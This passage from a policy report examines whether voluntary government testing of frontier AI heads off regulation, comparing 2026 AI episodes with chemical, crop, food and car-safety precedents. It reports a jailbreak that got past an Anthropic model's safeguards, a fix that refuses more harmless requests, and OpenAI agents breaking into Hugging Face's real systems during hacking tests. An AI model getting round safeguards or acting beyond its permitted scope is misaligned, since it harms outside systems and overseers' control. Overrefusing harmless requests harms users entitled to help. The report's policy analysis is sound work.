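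The administration's defenders complained more about Anthropic's attitude than about any measurement. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026) reports their account, including Sacks's denial that the order was related to the company's earlier disputes with the government. A source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. If so, officials punished the company for how it responded to a finding, and its earlier good test results didn't protect it.

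In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked which technical evaluations the order was based on, who had carried them out, and whether unrestricted open-weight models could do the same things. A statute on testing would normally settle these questions in advance.

Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained an extra safeguard that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Yet the June order had said it did not authorise requiring approval before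 a model's public release.

Anthropic also offered the government more than before, promising earlier access to new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for government research. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic didn't meet its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Anthropic, which had volunteered for testing in 2024, now faced a penalty for breaking its promises, rather like the developers in Han and colleagues' model. Unlike those developers, who choose whether to make the promise, Anthropic made its commitments while its best products were offline.

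### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 without a formal order. It showed the government its plans and the model's abilities before launching, and officials asked it to start with a small group of partners. It did so on 26 June, but said it didn't want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. It called the delay the best route to a wider release.

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had raised the concerns, and the administration would approve customers case by case. The Information reported this, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The August framework didn't exist yet, and the June order set no gap between release to trusted partners and release to the public, so officials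 were asking for something that no published rule described.

Testing probably mattered more here than it had for Anthropic. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, citing Axios, reports that CAISI ran additional tests and that OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions as they came up. Commerce then reportedly approved a broad launch, which followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process.

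Even so, others may have decided how to act on CAISI's results, as they did with Anthropic's models. Outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have delayed the model's release longer, because the government hasn't published the results or the standard.

### Does joining protect a developer?

OpenAI and Anthropic had been cooperating with government testers for almost two years, longer than any other American developer, yet both lost control over when they could sell their newest models. Volunteering for testing doesn't guarantee that officials will leave a company alone.

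Voluntary testing may still have helped, because officials who already know a model and its developers can settle a dispute faster. OpenAI's delay lasted less than two weeks. But no American holdout had a comparable dispute that summer, so there is nothing to compare these cases with. A holdout with a model as powerful as Mythos might have faced a longer ban or escaped notice.

Suppose joining voluntary testing costs a developer 10, and having its model held up by officials would cost it 60. If joining lowers the chance of a hold-up from 20 to 10 per cent, it saves the developer 6 on average, so the net cost of joining is 4. If testing instead shows officials something alarming and raises the chance to 30 per cent, the developer loses another 6 on average, so the net cost is 16. Staying out of testing wouldn't have hidden Fable's weakness, because Amazon found it after release without help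 from government testers.

The order could also discourage the reporting that testing depends on. Outsiders who find a flaw may hesitate to tell the government if the whole product might be withdrawn that evening, though a rival might be eager to report one. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". Anthropic responded by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would measure how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gets from Fable only what weaker models already offer would score low on the first measure.

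Improvised restrictions also give developers less reason to avoid a mandate. If each developer expects to lose 30 to orders like these, and a statute would end them, then a mandate costing 100 leaves it only 70 worse off. Cutting the chance of a mandate from 0.4 to 0.2 then saves each developer an expected 14 instead of 20. If the expected loss from such orders is 60, the saving falls to 8, which no longer covers the cost of joining.

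A company that already needs the government's permission in practice may prefer a law with deadlines and a right of appeal, and Anthropic seems to have reasoned in roughly this way. On the day it took Fable down, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and another person described the result as a "de-facto licensing regime".

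Two of the four House members who had questioned the order, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced separate bills on 23 July that would give officials explicit power to halt a model. Obernolte had begun drafting his, the FRONTIER Act, before the order. Lieu's came two days after OpenAI disclosed an accident.

### After the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing its agents for hacking ability in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's real systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) links the breach to the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

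The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems, under rules the Department of Homeland Security would have to write within 90 days. A company would have 15 days to report a serious incident. Homeland Security, once it had consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, could then make the company slow the system down or switch it off. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

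It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A system that a company offers to others is covered only if it also earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Taken literally, that would leave out open-weight models that are given away and models in their first months on sale, when officials know least about them.

The bill might not have applied to the breach either. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, and the breach began during a test of an unreleased model. Perhaps the sponsors had already written most of the text and only saw the breach as a good time to introduce it. They may also have wanted to avoid punishing companies for what they discover in tests, which would be sensible if testing were always contained.

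By late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January. He was also drafting a wider bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. An accident at a company that had volunteered for testing longer than almost any other had helped produce a proposal for a power to halt. Voluntary testing can't replace such a power.

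The White House reacted more mildly and kept its August framework voluntary. OpenAI's record of cooperation might have helped, because officials knew the company and were already talking to it, but the June order had settled that the framework would be voluntary.

Anthropic's experience also makes it hard to credit cooperation for the White House's decision not to make testing compulsory after OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Anthropic had been working with government testers for as long as OpenAI, yet officials forced it to withdraw two models over a flaw that had caused no known harm. Since both companies had similar records of volunteering, something else must explain most of the difference in treatment. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI's model was also unreleased, so there was no public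 product to withdraw.

### Preventing the accident that would bring a law

Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that it forestalls stricter regulation mainly by preventing accidents. A serious accident is probably the most likely cause of a harsh law. If testers find dangers early and developers fix them, legislators may never have a disaster to respond to, whether or not they have heard of CAISI.

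Suppose each of the five developers has a 6 per cent chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance that at least one of them has an accident is then about 27 per cent. Suppose also that testing halves a developer's risk, and that Congress has an 80 per cent chance of passing a mandate after an accident and a 10 per cent chance otherwise.

If all five developers join, the chance of an accident falls to about 14 per cent. That lowers the chance of a mandate by nearly 9 percentage points and saves each developer almost 9. If an accident would cost the developer responsible another 100, each saves 3 more, which brings the total to slightly more than the 10 that joining costs. A developer that joins alone saves less than 5. Preventing accidents therefore has the same free-rider problem, because the law that follows an accident binds every developer, however careful it has been.

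Here, though, one holdout doesn't ruin the scheme. With four members, the chance of an accident is still only about 17 per cent, unless the holdout is also the most reckless developer. If the holdout's own risk is 20 per cent, the overall chance is about 29 per cent, even with the other four being tested.

It is uncertain how far testing lowers the risk, and the events of summer 2026 offer only limited evidence that it does. Government and private testers had spent a long time on Fable's safeguards before Amazon's researchers got round them. Anthropic replies that the technique reached only low-risk behaviour, which the safeguards block as a precaution, and that no tester had found a general way to unlock the dangerous abilities. If that is right, the testing worked on what mattered most but still didn't protect the company, because officials reacted to a flaw that Anthropic considered minor.

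The Hugging Face breach is a harder case for defenders of voluntary testing, because the test itself created the danger. A government review shortly before release would have come too late to stop an accident inside the company. Officials would have needed to see how OpenAI ran its own experiments, which is closer to an auditor's work than to what CAISI's agreements provide. Voluntary guidance on such experiments came only in October.

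Finding a danger early can also bring a law closer. Mythos's hacking abilities became known in April through Anthropic's own cautious release, and within weeks the White House was reportedly considering a mandatory review. Testing forestalls regulation most easily when it finds flaws that a developer can fix quickly and quietly. Jailbreaks are harder to fix. Anthropic thinks making any model completely resistant to them is probably impossible, while officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass.

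A developer can fix its own models, but it can't reduce the risk that a rival's model causes an accident. A developer that has already paid for testing may therefore want Congress to require it of other developers too, which is close to what OpenAI asked for in September.

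## Voluntary testing and review of chemicals, nanomaterials, crops and food ingredients

American companies were volunteering safety data to regulators long before frontier AI models existed. Five such programs are close precedents for AI testing because, in each, a federal agency wanted to know whether a product was dangerous and asked companies for data before requiring it. Unlike CAISI, these agencies already had some legal power over the products.

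| Scheme | Threat of a rule | Breadth | What the testing found | Effect on rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated chemical tests, 1981–84 | Strong, since a statute and a court order pushed the agency to act | One chemical or group at a time | Useful data, sooner than a rule would have given it | Replaced rules until a court objected |
| High-volume chemicals, from 1998 | Explicit but slow | 69 per cent of chemicals by 2004 | Basic data on hazards | Confined rules to some of the leftovers, years later |
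| Nanomaterials, 2008–10 | Vague | Under 10 per cent of materials | Mostly gaps | A reporting rule in 2017, with no testing |
| Engineered crops, from 1992 | A mandatory notice, proposed in 2001 | Apparently every crop sold | Few problems, on companies' own data | The notice was never made final |
| Food ingredients, from 1997 | Weak until 2025 | Unknown | Few problems, on companies' own data | Voluntary for decades, now in question |

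### Agreements in place of test rules

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 because companies were selling thousands of chemicals that nobody had properly tested. The Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue a "test rule" requiring manufacturers to test a chemical at their own expense, using set methods and meeting set deadlines. Before issuing a rule, the EPA had to find that existing data were inadequate. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment were exposed to a lot of it.

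A committee of government scientists chose which chemicals to test first. After the committee named a chemical, the EPA had 12 months to start making a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. The agency fell behind, and in February 1980 a federal court ordered it to propose rules for 18 priority chemicals, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Costle* (1980).

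In late 1981 the EPA began letting manufacturers negotiate a testing programme with its scientists. If the two sides agreed, the EPA would not start writing a rule to require the tests. It argued that the Act called for a rule only where testing was "necessary" to get the data, and that testing by rule was not necessary if a company had already agreed to do it.

The agency also argued that negotiation was faster. Its officials told GAO, Congress's auditors, that a negotiated programme could have a chemical under test within 18 months of the committee's recommendation, while a final rule took at least two and a half to three years. In *EPA Implementation Of Selected Aspects Of The Toxic Substances Control Act* (1982), GAO accepted that the agreements were lawful but said their main weakness was that nobody could enforce them. A company broke the law if it missed a deadline in a test rule,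 but faced no penalty for missing one in an agreement.

The EPA replied that it could always issue a rule if a company broke its word. As in Glachant's model, a firm could still gain by cheating despite that threat. A manufacturer that signed, did nothing for a year and was then caught would have gained that year, plus the two and a half to three years it would take to issue the rule. Officials thought cheating was unlikely because the industry liked the arrangement and would want it to last.

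Voluntary testing did replace rules during these years. In October 1981, the EPA took the first formal step towards a rule on fluoroalkenes, a group of chemicals suspected of causing cancer and genetic damage. In June 1984 it ended that work and accepted a voluntary programme for four of the six chemicals in the group. The same month it withdrew a proposed rule on nitrobenzene, partly because the manufacturers were already testing it. For AI, there is no document in which an agency drops a particular rule and gives the companies' own testing as a reason.

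### NRDC v. EPA

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and a federation of trade unions sued the EPA. Two industry associations joined the case on the agency's side, including the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later known for its Responsible Care safety code. Judge Kevin Duffy ruled against the agency on the negotiated agreements that August in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1984).

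He found that the policy "subverts the statutory scheme". He reasoned that by negotiating for tests, the EPA had shown that it thought more data were needed, regardless of what it had formally declared. Congress had said how the agency should get such data, and the agency couldn't substitute a method it found more convenient. In more than seven years, the committee had named 73 chemicals and the EPA had not completed a single test rule.

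Duffy also listed what the public lost when an agreement replaced a rule: prompt public notice of the results, penalties for companies that didn't comply, the right of citizens to sue, and close court review of the agency's reasoning. A rule also preempted state and local testing programmes, a benefit that an agreement couldn't give manufacturers.

The judge preferred negotiation to "blind, often impractical, bureaucratic blundering", and NRDC didn't object to negotiation either. The judge wanted the agency to negotiate the tests and then write the result into a binding rule, and he ordered the two sides to work out a timetable for doing so.

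Critics of voluntary testing can draw support from the ruling, but it depended on the statute. Congress had required the EPA to start a rule or explain why not, and a court could enforce that duty. Congress has given CAISI no such duty. A group that considers the August 2026 framework a poor substitute for mandatory review can sue for documents, as Protect Democracy did, but it cannot point to a comparable law requiring officials to write a rule.

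### What enforceable agreements changed

In June 1986 the EPA issued rules for a new kind of agreement, the enforceable consent agreement. Companies choose whether to sign one, but are bound by it once they do. Under the current text of eCFR's *Procedures Governing Testing Consent Agreements and Test Rules*, a breach counts as a violation of the Act. It can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day before adjustment for inflation, and up to a year in prison if it is intentional. Citizens can also sue over a breach.

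Outsiders also gained a place in the negotiations, which are open to anyone who registers in time. The EPA must announce the negotiations, hold them in public and publish the minutes. It generally can't sign an agreement if a participant raises a specific, good-faith objection that the testing is inadequate. A manufacturer that refuses to join doesn't block the agreement, as long as those who sign can carry out the tests.

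Since 2010 the negotiators have had six months, with short extensions, before the talks end automatically. The EPA can then turn to a rule. When it set this deadline in *Amendments to Enforceable Consent Agreement Procedural Rules* (2010), the agency explained that these agreements let it avoid the formal findings and delay of a rule. So it kept most of the speed it had wanted in 1981 but gave up the informality.

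This resembles the penalties for broken promises that Han and colleagues recommend for AI, except that a chemical company that refuses to sign may face a test rule instead.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the set of commitments Anthropic made in June 2026 while under export controls. But the company made them in private talks, and outsiders could not object to the terms.

### What happened to the results

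Compulsory testing was also slow. By 1991, 15 years after the Act, the EPA had complete results for only 22 of the more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use. GAO's *EPA's Reviews of Chemicals* (1991) examined the 16 that the agency had finished reviewing. On average, they took eight years from the committee's recommendation to the end of the review, and the EPA took nearly four of those years to decide what testing to require.

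The quickest of the 16 was 2-chlorotoluene, which took four and a half years. It was also one of the four chemicals whose negotiated agreements Duffy had rejected. One chemical isn't enough to prove that voluntary testing was faster, but this case is consistent with EPA officials' claim that it was.

Even good data led to little regulation. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991), published a few months before the other report, found that the EPA had assessed 13 chemicals, considered three of them dangerous, and regulated none of those three. Two caused birth defects, and workers were exposed to both above safe levels. An estimated 839,000 workers came into contact with one of these two, which was used mainly to make nylon. The agency judged that none of the three posed a "significant or unreasonable" risk, but it had no criteria for what those words meant.

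This case is discouraging for advocates of mandatory AI testing, because the regulator had a statute, a supporting court order and the power to ban a product, and its tests still changed very little. Officials' willingness to act on a bad result mattered more than whether companies had tested voluntarily or under a rule.

### The High Production Volume Challenge

By the late 1990s the EPA still had little information about the chemicals that Americans used most. The EPA's *HPV Chemical List History* (1998) defines a high production volume (HPV) chemical as one of which companies make or import at least a million pounds a year. More than 90 per cent of these chemicals lacked some or all of the basic data needed to screen them for hazards, according to a 2004 report by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group.

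In 1998 the EPA, the chemical industry and a campaign group launched the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge, which covered about 2,800 chemicals. A company, or several together, would "sponsor" a chemical by submitting existing data and running any missing screening tests. The results would be public.

The EPA was open that the alternative to voluntary testing might be regulation. Its December 2000 notice, *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals*, described a single initiative made up of the voluntary Challenge, international work and "potential rulemaking" under the 1976 Act. Industry understood this, and a 2005 trade magazine article was titled *Voluntary action might head off additional regulatory measures*.

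Take-up was high. By January 2004, companies had sponsored 1,916 of the 2,782 chemicals on the main list, or 69 per cent, and another 154 were exempt. The Environmental Defense Fund counted 180 more separately. That left at most 532 chemicals, about a fifth of the list, which the EPA called "orphans".

The EPA was slow to require testing of the orphans, the chemicals without a sponsor. Its first proposed test rule, also from December 2000, covered 37 chemicals. According to the EPA's summary of the comments, the campaign group supported the rule but pointed out that it covered only 5 per cent of the orphans. That implies about 740 orphans at the time, so the number had fallen by more than a quarter by January 2004. The proposal may have frightened some companies into joining, but the two counts don't show why the number fell, and they may not be based on the same categories.

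Companies that still held out faced little regulatory pressure to test. The final rule, *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2006), came more than five years after the proposal and covered 17 chemicals. In 2008 the EPA proposed a second rule for 19 more, which it finalized in January 2011 as *Second Group of Chemicals*. *Third Group of Chemicals* followed that October and added 15.

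The EPA could propose a test rule for only 23 of what it considered the last 45 orphans. Denison and Tracy (2012), writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, explain that it could make the exposure findings the Act required only for those 23. For the rest it proposed a "significant new use rule", which makes a company notify the agency before it puts a chemical to a new use. Denison and Tracy praised this as an efficient solution, and perhaps it was, but it also shows how limited the original threat had been, since the EPA could not have carried it out against some of the holdouts.

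### Why did so many companies sponsor chemicals?

An HPV test rule required much the same screening tests as the Challenge, so by the earlier joining condition, companies had little reason to volunteer to forestall one. Even a company certain of a rule would only have broken even by volunteering. A company that put the chance of a rule at 5 per cent would have expected to pay 20 times as much by joining as by holding out.

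A simple fear of test rules therefore can't explain the 69 per cent take-up. Companies may have feared something worse than the tests, such as a new statute or a campaign that named their products. Sponsors could also share the cost with other makers of the same chemical, and some of the data already existed, so volunteering was often cheaper than running every test. The industry had also helped launch the scheme, which made it awkward for large members to stay out.

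Still, having some threat and a public list seems to have mattered. Companies developing new chemicals faced neither, since the 1976 Act didn't require them to test a chemical before sending it to the EPA for review. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reports that they generally didn't test them voluntarily.

The Challenge forestalled rules for the sponsored chemicals. The public arguably lost little, because the EPA got the screening data without writing hundreds of rules that it lacked the staff to write. For the orphan chemicals, which no company sponsored, the agency spent the Challenge's first years waiting for volunteers, and the rules that came later covered few chemicals. The Challenge is harder to blame for the slow rulemaking that followed, because the EPA had been just as slow in the 1980s, before the Challenge existed.

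The Challenge also didn't prevent a stricter statute. In June 2016 Congress rewrote the 1976 Act and let the EPA directly order the tests it needed to assess a chemical, without first making the findings about risk or exposure that the old law required. The main industry association supported the new law, which also restricted what states could do about chemicals that the EPA was reviewing. OpenAI has similarly asked for a national AI law to replace differing state rules. But the statute came eighteen years after the Challenge, and nobody could say with confidence whether the voluntary scheme delayed the law or brought it closer by showing what the EPA couldn't compel.

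### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are made of particles so small, usually under 100 nanometres across, that a substance may behave differently than it does in larger pieces. Scientists worried that workers might inhale the particles and that they would lodge in the lungs. In January 2008 the EPA started a voluntary scheme, described in its notice *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program*. In the basic part, companies would report what they already knew about the nanomaterials they made or used, and in the in-depth part they would work with the agency on new tests.

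By the July deadline only 13 companies had reported, according to Scientific American's *EPA set to study nanotech safety*, and three of those had agreed to the in-depth part. By December, 29 companies or associations had submitted information on 123 materials, and four companies were in the in-depth part. Technology Law Source (2009), a law blog, called the response "lukewarm, at best".

The EPA said that the scheme "can be considered successful", while admitting that many of the gaps in its knowledge remained. Its critics had a better case, because the submissions covered fewer than 10 per cent of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that the agency had identified as probably in commercial production, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009). Nanowerk (2009), citing the same group, reported that companies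 supplied data on toxicity or on what happens to the material in the environment for at most a few per cent of the nanomaterials.

The EPA also couldn't tell whether a company had reported on all of its nanomaterials or only on those it was willing to discuss, because nobody had asked participants to say. A frontier AI developer could likewise submit its flagship model and not disclose another, and outsiders wouldn't know because of the American framework's secrecy.

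Three factors probably contributed to nanomaterials doing so much worse than the HPV chemicals. The EPA published no list of products waiting for a sponsor, so a company that stayed out wasn't conspicuous. The agency had also proposed no rule, though it was already imposing conditions on some new nanomaterials one by one. And many of the firms were small and had little data to give. With only two schemes to compare, we can't separate the effects of these factors.

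The poor response pushed the agency towards compulsory measures. In January 2009 it was already considering how to use its legal powers to fill the gaps. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) said the scheme would run for one more year. The agency proposed a mandatory reporting rule in 2015 and finalized it in January 2017, nine years after the scheme began.

That rule is fairly mild. It makes companies report once on the nanomaterials they produce, including what they know about exposure and health effects, and give advance notice of some new ones, but it doesn't require new tests. In effect, the EPA made the basic part of the voluntary scheme compulsory and left out the in-depth part, which had attracted only four companies. The state laws on frontier AI likewise made publishing compulsory but not government testing.

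### Genetically engineered crops

In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would treat food from crops with genes added in a laboratory much like any other food. Companies are legally responsible for the safety of the food they sell, and the FDA can act against food that turns out to be unsafe. An added substance needs approval beforehand only if experts don't generally recognise it as safe. The agency still encouraged developers to consult it before they sold a new crop.

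In a consultation, the developer meets FDA officials early and later sends them a summary of its own tests. These compare the new plant with its conventional relatives and look for new toxins, possible allergens and changes in nutrition. The FDA doesn't grow or test the plant itself, but its scientists may ask for more information. When they are satisfied, the agency sends a letter saying it has no further questions. It doesn't approve the crop or declare it safe, and it reminds the developer in the letter that the developer remains responsible for safety.

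Calgene's slow-softening tomato, the Flavr Savr, went through the first such review in 1994. As far as the FDA could tell when it reviewed the policy in 2001, every developer with an engineered crop on the American market had taken part. By the 2020s the agency had completed well over 100 consultations.

Developers probably had stronger reasons for this than fear of a rule. Food manufacturers and grain traders don't want a crop that the FDA hasn't looked at, because one that later has to be withdrawn could contaminate an entire supply. Developers also needed permission from the Department of Agriculture for field trials, and from the EPA if the plant produced its own insecticide, so they were already dealing with regulators and had much of the data.

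Consultations have turned up few problems, though the attention to allergens was clearly worthwhile. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil nut protein into soybeans to make better animal feed. Tests showed that the protein could trigger reactions in people allergic to Brazil nuts. The company abandoned the product without being ordered to, but it also had strong commercial reasons to do so. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained in 2003 that developers hadn't always given the FDA the extra data it asked for.

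### The notice that was never made final

In May 2000 the Clinton administration said it would make consultation mandatory. That September, campaigners found traces of StarLink, a maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells, and manufacturers recalled hundreds of products. The FDA published its proposed rule in January 2001, two days before President Clinton left office. The rule would have required developers to notify the agency at least 120 days before selling food from a new engineered plant.

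The FDA never finalized the rule. Officials in the next administration defended the voluntary system, arguing that developers were using it anyway. This is one of the clearest cases of an agency letting a proposed mandate lapse and citing complete participation as the reason.

But participation had been just as complete in 2001, when the FDA proposed the rule. The agency then expected future crops to be more numerous and more complicated, and thought it shouldn't rely on every developer coming forward. A few years later the administration had changed, and a government inclined to regulate less could use the developers' good record to justify a decision it might have made anyway.

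Another reason for caution is that all developers already consulted, so a mandatory notice would have changed little for them, apart from setting a deadline and removing a right to refuse that they didn't use. For the same reason, the public may have lost little when the rule lapsed. But if a developer later decided not to consult, the FDA might learn about its crop only after people had eaten it. In 2024 the agency extended its voluntary approach to gene-edited plants, which smaller companies can afford to develop.

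### Food ingredients

The rules for food ingredients give companies more room to stay silent. A 1958 law requires the FDA's approval for a new food additive, but not for a substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). Congress intended this exemption for ordinary ingredients such as vinegar and pepper. But the law doesn't require the FDA to decide which substances qualify, so a company can hire experts, conclude that its new ingredient is GRAS, and start selling it without telling the FDA.

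In 1997 the FDA proposed a voluntary system of notices for food ingredients, which it ran on a trial basis until it finalized the rule in 2016. A company submits its evidence, and the FDA replies either that it has no questions or that the evidence is inadequate. A company that expects an unfavourable reply can ask the FDA to stop evaluating, and can still legally sell the ingredient on its own judgement that it is safe. The FDA publishes the notices and its replies.

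Companies had filed more than 1,000 notices with the FDA by 2025, about 75 a year. Nobody knows what share of new ingredients these notices cover. In 2011 researchers working with the Pew Charitable Trusts estimated that companies had declared about 1,000 substances safe without telling the agency. Under the crop scheme, by contrast, officials could see what was being planted.

The notices rest on the companies' own judgement. Neltner and colleagues examined 451 of them in a 2013 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and found that in every case the people who had judged the ingredient safe were employees of the company, employees of a consultant it had hired, or members of a panel that the company or consultant had picked. Their judgements may still be correct, but the only independent check on them is the FDA's review, which companies can avoid.

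In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish from the company Daily Harvest. The suspected cause was tara flour, a protein ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA had not evaluated the flour before people ate it. It did so afterwards, and concluded in 2024 that the flour was not generally recognised as safe.

Congress's auditors had recommended in 2010 that the FDA require companies to tell it about these decisions, but the agency kept notices voluntary in its 2016 rule. Campaigners challenged that rule in the same federal court in New York that had decided *NRDC v. EPA*, and lost in 2021. The results differed because the chemicals statute required the EPA to make a rule or explain why it had not, while the food statute has no provision on notices.

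### The move to make notices mandatory

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to look into ending companies' practice of declaring ingredients safe on their own. The government's regulatory agenda, published that September, set October 2025 as the target date for proposing a rule to make notices mandatory, but the FDA missed that date. Notices will remain voluntary until the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule, a process that took 19 years for the rule that set up voluntary notices.

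A mandatory rule might also be challenged in court. In the 2021 decision, the court said that the statute doesn't require notices, and a company could cite this to argue that the FDA needs a new law from Congress to demand them.

The new element in this change was a health secretary who had campaigned against food additives. Critics had made the same complaints for 15 years under both parties, and the auditors' recommendation had not persuaded the agency. It would therefore be wrong to credit the voluntary notices, or their low breadth, with the change. The lesson for AI developers that hope to forestall a mandate is that regulators' forbearance can last for decades and still depend on who is in office.

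### Where AI differs

The most obvious difference is that frontier AI models are replaced much faster than chemicals. The EPA took an average of eight years to test and review a chemical, and nine years to turn its nanomaterials scheme into a rule. Companies may sell a chemical for half a century, so a rule that arrives eight years late still protects people for most of that time. A mandate on frontier models that arrived even three years late would miss several generations.

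Chemicals also stay the same, so a measurement of how toxic a substance is to fish remains useful for as long as anyone makes that substance. This made the HPV Challenge worth doing even as a single round. A test of last year's AI model provides little information about this year's, so AI testing has to continue, and a developer can drop out at any point.

The agencies had much more legal power than CAISI has. Without waiting for Congress, the EPA could begin work on a test rule and the FDA could propose a mandatory notice. Either could also offer a company something definite in return for volunteering, as the EPA did when it dropped its work on fluoroalkenes. CAISI can't threaten a developer with a rule or promise to withhold one. Only Congress, the states or the White House can make that threat, and none of them is a party to the testing agreements. Volunteering is therefore probably less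 likely to help AI developers forestall rules, because the officials they satisfy don't decide whether to regulate.

AI testing is more independent of the developer than the older schemes. CAISI and UK AISI run their own tests, often on versions of a model with the safeguards removed, whereas the FDA reads a summary of the developer's own experiments and the EPA mostly relies on laboratories that the manufacturer pays. But the older schemes were far more open about the results. Sponsors published their data on HPV chemicals, and anyone can look up the FDA's letter about a genetically engineered maize.

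Of the five, the crop consultations probably resemble AI testing most closely, since they involved a handful of large developers, nearly all of which took part. They suggest that near-complete participation can make it easy for a reluctant government to let a mandate lapse. But AI developers seem to face less commercial pressure to take part. A seed company that skipped the FDA consultation would have struggled to find buyers for its grain, while few customers so far refuse a model because CAISI hasn't tested it.

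## Voluntary safety schemes in cars, video games, gene research, chemical plants and nuclear power

Carmakers, game publishers, geneticists, chemical companies and nuclear utilities have all offered their own safety measures while governments were considering rules. Most of these schemes began decades ago, so we can see what rules followed. It is mostly too early to do that for frontier AI testing.

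### The carmakers' braking pledge

An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras or radar to detect a vehicle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In September 2015, ten carmakers promised to fit such systems to their light vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, announced the promise with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body.

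By March 2016 twenty carmakers had joined, together accounting for more than 99 per cent of American sales. They agreed to make a collision warning and automatic braking standard on nearly all cars and lighter trucks by September 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans three years later. They also agreed to report their progress every year, and NHTSA (2016) announced that Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, would help monitor it.

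Three consumer groups petitioned NHTSA in January 2016 for a rule instead of a pledge. They argued that nobody could enforce the pledge and that its tests were too easy. The pledge also left out a feature that adds braking force when the driver presses the pedal too gently. In May the Center for Auto Safety (2016) and its partners wrote to NHTSA again, reminding the agency that it had already begun work on a braking rule for heavy vehicles.

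NHTSA denied the petition in January 2017. It argued in the Federal Register (2017) that the pledge, together with safety ratings from NHTSA and other groups, would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule. It also said that it had more urgent rules to write and could still start on this one if the carmakers fell short.

This is a clear case of forbearance, since NHTSA refused to begin a particular rule and gave voluntary action as a reason. But the agency had helped to arrange the pledge and had announced the first version four months before the petition arrived, so the carmakers may not have changed its mind.

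NHTSA mainly argued that a voluntary scheme would be faster. It told reporters that a mandate would "realistically" take until 2025, according to *Automakers, Safety Officials Make Crash Avoidance Systems Standard by 2022*. IIHS estimated that getting crash avoidance systems three years earlier would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

The carmakers did roughly what they had promised. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that all 20 fitted automatic braking to more than 95 per cent of the lighter vehicles they built in the year to August 2023. A year earlier, General Motors, Porsche and Maserati had each fitted it to 73 per cent or less. The carmakers supplied these figures themselves, and some left out cars with manual gearboxes. General Motors had fitted automatic braking to only 6 per cent of its heavier vehicles, though the deadline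 for those wasn't until 2025.

The pledge probably achieved more than ratings alone would have. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports that when the agency used ratings to encourage stability control and rear-view cameras, only about 70 per cent of vehicles had them. About 90 per cent of light vehicles made in 2022 had automatic braking. The comparison is rough because the technologies differ in cost and demand.

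The pledge covered many cars but set a low standard for their braking systems. Cars were tested at 12 and 25 miles per hour, and a system passed if it cut the speed by 10 miles per hour in one test or by 5 in both. A car travelling at 25 could therefore hit the vehicle in front at 15 and still count towards the total. Most crashes that kill or injure people happen at speeds above 25.

Congress ordered a rule in November 2021, ten months before the pledge's first deadline, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. The rule requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to brake for pedestrians by day and in the dark. NHTSA expected it to save at least 362 lives a year. The agency now believed voluntary measures should supplement its standards rather than replace them.

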